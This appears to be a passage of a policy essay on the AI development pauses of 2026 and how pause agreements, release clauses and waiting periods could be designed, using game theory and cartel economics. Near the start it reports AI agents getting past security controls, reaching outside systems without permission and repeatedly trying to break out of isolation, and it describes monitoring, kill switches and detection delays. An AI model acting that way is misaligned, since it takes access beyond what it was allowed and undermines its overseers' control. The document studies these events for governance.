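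The public learned of the shortfall ten months after the promise, and only because staff talked anonymously to a reporter. Some stayed anonymous because they feared losing their shares in the company. If a leak took that long during a six-month pause, the pause would be over before the public learned of a shortfall.

To make a compute promise that outsiders could verify, a developer would state a number of chip-hours per month on a named generation of chips, specify which teams may use them, and raise the number in step with its total compute. Someone would also have to count the chip-hours used. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Assessors with such access could compare the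 compute cluster's job records with the promise every month and publish the result. They should also report the total compute used for research and training, because a developer can meet any target for safety compute and still speed up by renting more chips.

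## What the AI company pauses of 2026 stopped and what they cost

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its research three times, and in November Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run. OpenAI's agents had got past security controls during tests and training and reached outside systems without permission. Anthropic was not responding to an incident, according to the passage of Amodei's November essay that StanislavKrym quotes.

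OpenAI described its first two halts on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The third became public on 25 September, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Condon counts only two halts in three months, presumably because the July and August measures had no clear break between them.

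| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | Jobs without those tools | Each job had to meet new security rules |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Research that met the new rules | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
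| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers | OpenAI's confidence in "additional safeguards" |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | Its other research | A higher standard of security and alignment |

None of these conditions refers to a rival. In August OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold indefinitely while it used smaller runs to look for more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

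### How OpenAI went back to work

OpenAI imposed the July halt all at once but lifted it gradually. It soon restored a limited and more secure way of running code, then reviewed the paused jobs one at a time. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first. Safety and alignment work was the first to move to more secure systems, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's upcoming model, had yet to move.

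The formula for lost lead assumes that all jobs restart on the same date, but OpenAI's jobs restarted over weeks. OpenAI spent much of that time working out which jobs were dangerous. A developer could do this sorting beforehand by listing what each job can access. The next halt would then stop fewer jobs, and they would restart sooner.

OpenAI did not get all of its old speed back either. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the inference it covers, so on a fixed number of chips that work would run at about 83 percent of its former pace (1 ÷ 1.2). Research as a whole slows by less, because only some of it is monitored inference. This slowdown continues for as long as the monitoring does, whereas the pauses lasted days or weeks.

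The September pause lasted 11 days. It covered training, evaluation and any use of the models with tools, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. According to the same report, OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the incident occurred and started a new one with more training against such behaviour. If the abandoned run had been three weeks old (an invented figure), OpenAI would have lost more time by discarding it than by pausing. A release clause allows a developer to resume work, but that helps less if the stopped work is no longer usable.

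OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either. The compute bill alone could be large. At the rent SpaceX charges Anthropic, 100,000 chips cost about $140 million for 11 days, whether or not they are used. OpenAI could have moved many of its chips to other work, so this is closer to an upper limit for each 100,000 chips than an estimate.

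OpenAI also held back a finished model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Holding back a release costs a company sales, but it slows research only if the company also stops using the model internally.

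These restarts are poor evidence about capacity hedges. Few training teams break up and few chip leases run out in 11 days. OpenAI's products also kept earning money. The delays came from security work that the company had to finish before it could safely continue. A year-long pause could bring all the staffing and compute problems that these pauses were too short to cause.

### Who decided that it was safe

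The statement Condon quotes set a loose condition, since only OpenAI could say when it was confident. In practice, OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Training resumed six days after the public heard about the pause.

The October restart probably did not have to pass the kind of documented safety check that OpenAI was developing. The full version of that check is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Three days before the restart, OpenAI was still calling this an "aspirational north star".

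OpenAI set out more lasting conditions on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞 reports that frontier training now runs without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation that OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break through. A model needs a safety review before staff can use it outside that isolation, and another before the public can use it. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

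These conditions are clearer than September's, and they apply before anything has gone wrong, but OpenAI still makes the decision. A rival that had agreed to pause alongside it would have no say in whether the conditions had been met and no right to see the evidence.

### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI has also built a central off switch for its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. The halt takes effect in the shared systems that run the models, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into each program.

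The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the job, and in September that decision was the slow part. Monitoring software flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, yet OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Its August rules had told staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least for the most serious alerts. Either this alert ranked lower or the staff missed the deadline. A rule that stops the job automatically after 30 minutes, unless somebody chooses to keep it running, would remove the doubt. It would also cause more needless halts, which matters less if stopping and restarting a single job causes little disruption.

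Control Room could help check a pause as well as impose one. It tracks every such job, so an evaluator with access to its records could see which models were running and what had stopped. It is less suited to checking a promise like Anthropic's, because a model in pretraining mostly learns from existing text and produces little output. An evaluator would need separate records of the chips to tell whether a pretraining run had begun.

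### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The main aims were to improve the alignment of its models and protect their weights from theft. The delay ends when Anthropic decides that it has met its own standard.

The delay had already begun when Amodei announced it on 30 November. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one generation of models and been about to use its compute for later stages of training anyway. NATO governments suspected the same of the Soviet test moratorium, as an earlier section described. Jacob Young replied to Archimedes that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

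That may be true, but it would be slow. The public learned of OpenAI's broken compute promise after ten months, and Anthropic's delay could be over in six weeks. It would be better for a developer to give an outside evaluator the planned start date and size of each large run well before anyone considers a delay. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so it already has people who could keep such a record.

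Anthropic has also moved staff. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, reads the essay as saying that a significant number of researchers are moving from capability work to alignment and safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much this slows Anthropic's work without knowing who moved, from which teams, and for how many hours. In September, 北京商报 reported that Anthropic had transferred about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training. It gave no source, and it attached the title of OpenAI's August post to the September announcement, so the figure needs confirmation. If it is right, the transfer would mainly slow Anthropic's products, since product engineers do not develop frontier models.

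Investors did not seem alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, in a record offering that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The rise is weak evidence against wolajacy's fear that any pause would scare investors away, since it covers one day's trading and investors may have been calm because they expected the delay to change very little.

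### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland reported an AI Futures Project estimate that the delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only 2 to 3 days, which would mean about 94 percent of normal progress continued during the six weeks.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all of Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. In the model, AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which speeds up the development of their successors. If only one pretraining run is delayed, existing models continue to develop better methods, which the postponed run can presumably use when it starts. The estimate is also the middle of a wide range, and the true figure would be higher if the next pretraining run turned out to be unusually important for automating research.

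Amodei and Lifland are probably measuring different things. If two companies are three months apart, six weeks is nearly half the gap between their model releases, and customers may well switch to whichever company has the better model that month. Two or three days is about 3 percent of that gap and refers to how soon somebody reaches a dangerous capability. Both could be right, in which case Anthropic has accepted a real commercial risk to give the world very little extra time to prepare.

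Amodei wanted the delay mainly to make the next model better aligned and harder to steal, and an estimate in days does not measure either benefit. Judging the delay therefore requires knowing what Anthropic did with the six weeks. If the goal of a restraint is to buy time, delaying one pretraining run is a poor choice.

### How a waiting period works

The same essay describes a restraint that the AI Futures Project estimates would gain more time. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei proposes that legislation set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency lengthen it. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

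Lifland estimates the effect on two milestones: an AI system as good as the best human AI researchers, which could fully automate AI research, and one that could do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model to estimate the effect on a third milestone, superintelligence.

| Waiting period, kept throughout | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
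|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The superintelligence figures come from the same group's work as the others, so they don't independently confirm them. They do show why the delay can be longer than the wait. Each model helps to build the next, so the wait sets the developer back again with every model. Each setback is small, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

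If the previous model gets research done at 80 percent of the new one's speed, a 14-day wait delays research by 2.8 days, and the delays would add up to 37 days only after about 13 models in a row. So a developer that tries the wait on one or two models will hardly slow down. Lifland still values Anthropic's experiment as practice.

The estimates for the longer period are also generous. Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer could make a series of modest improvements and use each one immediately. If Anthropic waits while a close rival does not, the rival may also reach the milestones first.

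Gould and Bostock object that Amodei's proposals would not produce the extra year or two he wants. Between their two results, each extra day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate held, a year's delay would require waiting about six months. This extrapolates a long way from two points, but it is consistent with Lifland's advice to make the period longer than 90 days.

A drafter also has to decide when the waiting period starts. If it starts when training ends, a developer can use an unfinished version of the model for research before then. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes applying the wait to every checkpoint, or saved copy of a model, once the model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the checkpoint's exact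 weights, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the period ended. The wait would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90.

Under annawang's proposal, the developer could keep training the model while waiting. A rule that also stopped training would give developers a reason to submit fewer copies for testing, and better methods would accumulate during the delay and produce a larger jump afterwards. In an emergency, an auditor could release one named copy early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage. A standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

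A waiting period is unusually easy to reverse. The model is ready, the team is at work and the chips are running, so the restart time is close to zero. If a rival dropped its own wait, a developer could respond the same day. In the example above, the developer would have lost at most 2.8 days on its current model, plus what it lost on earlier ones before it noticed the defection. Defection is hard to notice because a company that uses a new model too early does so on its own computers. Filed hashes would help if an auditor could also see which models were doing the research. Control Room keeps that kind of record.

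### What a rival could have changed

None of the 2026 pauses tested a release clause, because none had a term that a rival could trigger. OpenAI's August post doesn't mention competitors. Amodei mentions them to show how much Anthropic could lose by delaying, and he hopes they will follow its example, but the delay doesn't depend on whether they do. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards on the day his essay came out, as Lotz reports, but neither company offered to stop a run if the other did.

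Rivals would have found it hard to join in anyway, because the announcements came late. OpenAI announced the September pause five days after it began, and its two-week pause apparently after it had ended. Anthropic's delay had also begun before the company announced it. A company that wants others to follow has to publish the terms at the start, and preferably some days before.

A release clause would also have been a mistake for OpenAI's pauses. If a competitor had started a huge training run on 23 September, OpenAI would still have had a network from which its models could reach the internet, and restarting early would have made a second incident more likely without slowing the competitor. A developer that stops to repair a fault should stay stopped until it has repaired it, whatever its rivals are doing. A release clause makes more sense for a restraint such as a waiting period, where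 the developer believes it could continue safely but holds back to give everyone more time.

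## What easy reversal does to trust and to restraint

Anthropic could end its 14-day waiting period at any time. That makes the wait easy to try but gives rivals little reason to rely on it. A developer that secretly planned to race would willingly join a pause it could leave the next day, so the others would learn almost nothing from its decision to join. And if every party keeps its chips running and its training team in practice, all of them stay within weeks of full-speed development, however long the pause lasts.

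Few would join a pause that nobody could leave. *Flexibility in International Agreements* (Helfer, 2013) compares exit provisions to insurance policies, because they limit what a state loses if a treaty turns out worse than expected.

### An exit that costs something

Most trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend a concession without breaking the treaty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that have agreed to keep tariffs low. In each period, companies press their government for protection, and nobody can predict how hard they will press. A government may raise its tariffs for one period if it accepts a penalty, and then it returns to the agreed tariffs.

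Negotiators do best to set a moderate penalty for temporarily escaping a treaty's limits. If the penalty is too low, governments escape constantly and the treaty restrains little, but a penalty that is too high leaves a government under severe pressure better off abandoning the treaty for good. Accepting the penalty also shows the other side that the government intends to come back.

The record of the GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, fits this account. Its escape clause entitled injured exporters to compensation or retaliation, and governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the anti-dumping rules, which carried no such penalty, more than 2,000 times from 1970. The escape clause also required stronger proof of injury, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Vague conditions also make exit easier. Under the postwar exchange-rate system, a country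 could devalue in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a phrase whose meaning even economists could not agree on, and governments invoked it often.

Escape clauses also make a treaty easier to conclude. Parties bargain harder over terms they expect to be bound by for decades, and they concede more readily if they can adjust the terms later.

Rosendorff and Milner found no clauses for temporary escape in the main Cold War arms control treaties. They suggest that leaders faced fewer domestic surprises over missiles than over trade. An AI pause looks more like trade in this respect, because it would cut the income of large companies with investors and lobbyists. Governments will therefore probably want some way to escape it.

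Their clause, however, covers a party's own troubles, while a release clause applies when a rival defects. Requiring the injured party to give something up for its release would punish the victim. An AI agreement therefore needs two exits with different terms. A party that responds to a confirmed defection should owe nothing in return. A party that wants relief for its own reasons could exceed its training cap once if it later gives up one and a half times as much compute.

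An end date is another kind of flexibility. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, studied a random sample of international agreements and found that states were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when the future was more uncertain and when they were more risk-averse. If that pattern holds, governments would want an end date in an AI agreement. But this is evidence about what states write into treaties, and weaker evidence that flexible treaties restrain them more.

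### How long a defection can go unanswered

A simple model from game theory gives the conditions for restraint to be worth keeping. Two parties each choose every month whether to hold back or defect, and there is no final month. Each gets a payoff *c* in every month that both hold back. A party that defects gets a higher payoff *t* for *D* months, until the other party's response takes effect. After that, the defector gets a payoff *p*, lower than *c*, every month. The discount factor *d* measures patience. If *d* is 0.95, a payoff next month is worth 95 percent of the same payoff now.

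Holding back for ever is worth *c* / (1 − *d*). Defecting is worth *t* for *D* months and *p* from then on:

[*t*(1 − *d*ᴰ) + *p* *d*ᴰ] / (1 − *d*)

Restraint holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

*d*ᴰ ≥ (*t* − *c*) / (*t* − *p*)

If *t* is 5, *c* is 3 and *p* is 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95 a month, *D* can then be as long as 13.5 months. A more patient party, with a discount factor of 0.98, would still hold back if the response took 34 months.

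*D* is the sum of the detection, decision and restart times in the formula for lost lead. In the earlier worked example, *D* was 2.5 months with capacity ready and 6 months with capacity dismantled, both well within 13.5 months.

Economists use the same reasoning for cartels, in which companies agree to keep prices high and each is tempted to undercut the rest. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the condition for two identical companies that share a market. Their condition also has 0.5 on the right-hand side, so the limit is again 13.5 months. With four companies, the limit falls to 5.6 months, because each has a smaller share to lose and three rivals' customers to win. A pause among several AI developers would need a faster response for a similar reason.

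### Spare capacity helps cheats and those who punish them

A capacity hedge lets a party restart quickly, whether or not it has good reason to. If ready capacity raises *t* from 5 to 9, the right-hand side of the condition rises to 0.75 and the longest tolerable response time falls from 13.5 months to 5.6. But the other party's ready capacity may also make retaliation harsher. If that lowers *p* from 1 to −3, the right-hand side returns to 0.5 and the longest tolerable response time returns to 13.5 months.

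Brock and Scheinkman (1981), in *Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, found both effects in cartels. If an industry can produce only slightly more than the cartel sells, the threat of a price war deters no one, because even producing at full capacity would barely lower prices. As more companies join, each with its own factory, the threat grows and can hold the cartel together. But with even more companies, each one's share of the cartel's profit becomes so small that cheating becomes worthwhile again.

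Cartels may therefore keep factories idle as a threat. In Davidson and Deneckere's model in *Excess Capacity and Collusion* (1986), every collusive outcome involves excess capacity, and weaker collusion involves less of it. *Dynamic Duopoly* (Benoit and Krishna, 1987) treats idle capacity as an enforcement cost that keeps a cartel's profits below a monopoly's. Companies that can change their capacity easily may avoid this cost. An AI developer could likewise do without idle chips if it could rent chips at short notice, but it could not do so in a shortage like that of early 2026.

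The evidence that spare capacity helps sustain restraint is mixed. Normann and Fonseca ran pricing experiments with two or three companies and found that more capacity led to lower prices. They saw limited signs of tacit collusion, and only between two companies with little capacity. *Cartel Stability under Capacity Constraints* points out that the theory covers whether members would cheat but not whether companies want to be members. It predicts that large cartels will fail when excess capacity is high. That objection applies to AI as well. By the earlier estimate, leaving 100,000 chips idle costs their owner about $370 million a month in lost rent and running costs, so a developer might leave a pause just to avoid that cost.

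A threat of harsh retaliation, like any threat to restart, must also be believable. In Gan's baseline, a race carries a 40 percent probability of catastrophe, and restarting is worthwhile. If that probability rises above about 53 percent and the other figures stay the same, restarting is no longer worthwhile. Extra readiness can therefore weaken the threat it was meant to support if it makes a race more dangerous.

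### What the cartel model leaves out

A company that secretly undercuts its partners gains some months of extra sales, but an AI developer that cheats might gain a system that lets it prevent anyone from responding. If its breakout time is shorter than *D*, it never receives the lower payoff *p*, so it won't be deterred however patient it is. The longest tolerable response time is therefore 13.5 months or the breakout time, whichever is shorter.

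How often a defector could win outright is uncertain. In Gan's baseline, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. This is because the follower no longer benefits from the leader's discoveries, and its own research is much slower. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if it can use it before then, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

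The model also assumes that the gain from cheating is the same every month. But when AI helps to build AI, each month of secret work can make the next more productive. If the extra gain from cheating starts at 2, as in the first example, but grows by 10 percent a month, the limit falls from 13.5 months to just under 10. At 20 percent, it falls to about 8 months.

Progress by outsiders shortens the limit further. Ivaldi and colleagues find that cartels are harder to sustain when an outsider might invent something that wipes out the existing companies, because members then care less about future punishment. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that an outsider makes an AI pause irrelevant, the limit falls from 13.5 months to 6.8 months.

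Monitoring can also deter a rival without making a country safe from it. In Gan's example, cutting the chance of missing a secret advance from about two in three to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most that either country would pay for. A government that doubts its rival's rationality or its own estimate of the payoffs may want that level of certainty but be unable to get it.

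### Setting the limits by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026, written before a planned meeting of the American and Chinese presidents, would design an AI pause around breakout time. The idea comes from the Iran nuclear deal, which kept Iran about a year away from having the material for a bomb. The pause would allow a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or enable a biological weapons attack.

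The target is long because the estimate is so uncertain. Uranium enrichment is fairly predictable, but AI progress is harder to predict because each advance can speed up the next. If the overseers aim for three years and are badly wrong, they may still have one year, but if they aim for one year, the same error may leave them four months.

The overseers could lengthen breakout time by allowing weaker models or fewer chips. A pause that permitted a stronger model with half as many chips might leave the same breakout time as one that permitted a weaker model. The overseers would also adjust the limit. For example, if someone published a method that made training much more efficient, the overseers could order developers to delete their best permitted model and go back to the previous one.

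The proposal favours deleting some models at the outset, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's best models of the time. It estimates that self-improving AI was only one to two years away at the current rate of progress, so a freeze at the existing frontier would not achieve its aim. Deleting models is the opposite of a capacity hedge because it deliberately removes something that would make a restart quick.

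Deletion alone would not reliably meet the target of two to three years. The proposal estimates that the best models anyone can download are six to eight months behind the frontier, and nobody can delete every copy of those. Setting developers back that far would raise the estimate of one to two years to between 18 and 32 months. Meeting the target reliably would therefore depend on limiting chips. A developer could also hide a copy of a deleted model, because the weights fit on ordinary storage drives. That copy would become more valuable as others deleted more of their models.

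Whether the parties should dismantle capacity depends on how they would respond to a defection. Suppose they need one month to detect it and another to decide what to do, while a defector needs four months of full-speed work to reach the dangerous capability.

| | Both have capacity ready | Both have dismantled it |
|---|---|---|
| Restart time | 0.5 months | 4 months |
| Defector reaches the dangerous capability | Month 4.5 | Month 8 |
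| Complying party is back at full speed | Month 2.5 | Month 6 |
| Time left to stop the defector after the decision | 2.5 months | 6 months |

The complying party returns to full speed two months before the danger in both cases, because the longer restart delays both sides equally. Dismantling therefore doesn't help a party that plans only to restart its own work. It does help governments that intend to stop the defector by cutting off its chips or power, because they have 6 months to do so instead of 2.5.

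### False alarms

In August 1997, a tremor led American officials to suspect that Russia had tested a nuclear device on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. By November, experts reviewing the evidence for the CIA had concluded that the tremor came from beneath the Kara Sea, well away from the test site, and was not a nuclear explosion. Under the American law of 1992, a Russian test would have ended the ban on American tests. The United States did not act on the suspicion, but if the law had lifted the ban as soon as monitors reported a test, the ban would have ended by mistake.

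Even a low rate of false alarms adds up. If there is a 5 percent chance of one each month, a three-year pause has only a 16 percent chance of avoiding them all. Most alarms may also be false. Suppose a rival defects in one month out of 100 and the monitors always notice, but they raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the honest months. Only about one alarm in six is then real. If the clause requires a second, independent check with the same error rate, four out of five confirmed alarms are real. The two checks have to rely on different evidence, such as power use and interviews with staff, or the same error may affect both.

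A false alarm can also lead both parties to restart. If one party restarts because it wrongly believes the other has defected, the other sees a real restart, and its own release clause takes effect. Quick restarts make this more likely because they leave less time to discover the error.

Cartels face a similar problem when a company loses sales and cannot tell whether a partner has cheated or customers have stopped buying. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a solution in which the companies fight a temporary price war and then return to the high price. The war has to be just long enough to make cheating unprofitable, since some wars will start when no one has cheated.

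An AI release clause could expire in the same way. With the first set of payoffs and a response time of 2.5 months, a release of about three months is enough to deter cheating. If the response takes 6 months, the release has to last almost nine months. If false alarms came every 20 months on average, an agreement with three-month releases would be in force about 87 percent of the time, while a permanent release would end it at the first alarm.

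Unlike companies, which can return to the old price after a price war, AI developers cannot undo what they learn in three months of racing. If a pause begins close to a dangerous capability, even one accidental release might be too many. A party that resumes development on suspicion should therefore have to accept stricter limits for as long as it raced, if inspectors clear its rival.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

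If companies keep building data centres during a pause, they finish it with far more compute than they had at the start. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and the speed of research grows with the square root of compute. After a two-year pause, developers would have 16 times as many chips and could do research four times as fast. The AI Futures Project warns that, for this reason, the end of an international agreement could lead to a very rapid takeoff.

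The extra compute also offsets part of the delay from a pause. Gan assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. With the same growth rates, a 12-month halt at the start of that period would delay its end by only about 5 months. A 12-month halt beginning in month 15 would delay it by about 10.6 months, because little work would remain for the extra chips to speed up. Someone who wants a pause mainly to gain time should therefore prefer a late one, if nobody has reached a dangerous capability by then.

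Faster progress after a pause is not necessarily more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a pause in which researchers learn nothing. A developer with more chips then passes through the later stages faster, so it spends less time with each dangerous model. In the paper's example, a pause that starts before month 12.8 lowers the total risk, because this benefit outweighs the risk of keeping the current model in use for longer. A later pause raises the total risk. The result assumes that the danger of training stronger models rises in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, because people have less time to notice problems, the catch-up could add risk even after an early pause. Safety research during the pause would improve the outcome in either case.

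Accumulated chips also shorten breakout time while the pause lasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would partly address this. Inspectors would locate existing chips and track new ones. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

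These rules make it hard to build a secret cluster, but a government could still openly seize the monitored data centres on its territory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for catching secret violations don't prevent open ones. Carlsmith also notes that better algorithms make any compute that escapes the restraint more powerful, which may limit how long an agreement can stay stable. The treaty therefore restricts research on algorithms too, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

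A drafter could limit the growth of compute directly by capping the total number of chips, but that would also restrict the use of existing models. Two measures in Gan's example prolong cooperation without limiting chips. In the basic case, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. Committing to the same amount of verified safety research extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start.

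When a pause ends as planned, the limit on compute could rise in steps. Doubling it every two months would spread the 16-fold increase in Gan's model over eight months. A party responding to a defection can't wait that long, so the agreement needs one schedule for a planned end and a faster one for when a defection releases parties from the limit.

### Consultation, partial release and matched readiness

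A consultation period protects against false alarms with the least loss of lead. A complying party working at half speed loses a quarter of a month of lead by waiting two weeks. If it needs half a month to prepare its restart and may do so during the consultation, the consultation adds no delay. Consultation helps little if the breakout time is only a few weeks, which is another reason to set the limits well below the dangerous level.

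A partial release does less damage when the alarm is false, because the complying party is allowed only to match what its rival has done. But it also deters less. If *p* is 2 instead of 1 in the first example, the longest tolerable response falls from 13.5 months to 7.9. It also requires the complying party to know how large the breach is, which Britain and the United States badly misjudged in 1938. Partial release therefore suits breaches that inspectors can measure, such as chips above a declared number.

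Matched readiness addresses a different danger, in which one party keeps its capacity while the other gives it up. The table combines the payoffs above with the response times from the earlier worked example.

| Defector's capacity | Complying party's capacity | *t* | *p* | Longest response that deters | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantled | Dismantled | 5 | 1 | 13.5 months | 6 months |
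| Ready | Ready | 9 | −3 | 13.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Dismantled | Ready | 5 | −3 | 27 months | 2.5 months |
| Ready | Dismantled | 9 | 1 | 5.6 months | 6 months |

Restraint fails only in the last row, where a party that could restart at once faces one that could not. The payoffs are invented, but research on cartels suggests the same pattern. Ivaldi and colleagues show that unequal capacity makes collusion harder, because the larger company gains more by cheating and has less to fear from the smaller one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI agreements that rely on verification. A state could abandon such an agreement suddenly, but its rivals could do the same as soon as they noticed, so it would be hard for the defector to build a large lead. The paper concludes that this would probably make the agreement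 more stable, provided the agreement dealt with the dangers for as long as verification worked.

Two countries can promise equal readiness more easily than they can measure it. Having equal numbers of staff or chips would not make them equally ready if one side's were better, so inspectors should compare how quickly each side restarts in the same kind of unannounced drill. A country with far fewer chips could not match its rival however well it prepared, so the rival might have to put some of its chips out of use or accept a lower cap.

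Two parties can also match each other by both dismantling their capacity. This gives governments more time to stop a defector, but it leaves both parties exposed to a third developer that never joined the agreement. If such a developer is close behind and nobody can stop it, the two parties have good reason to keep their capacity.
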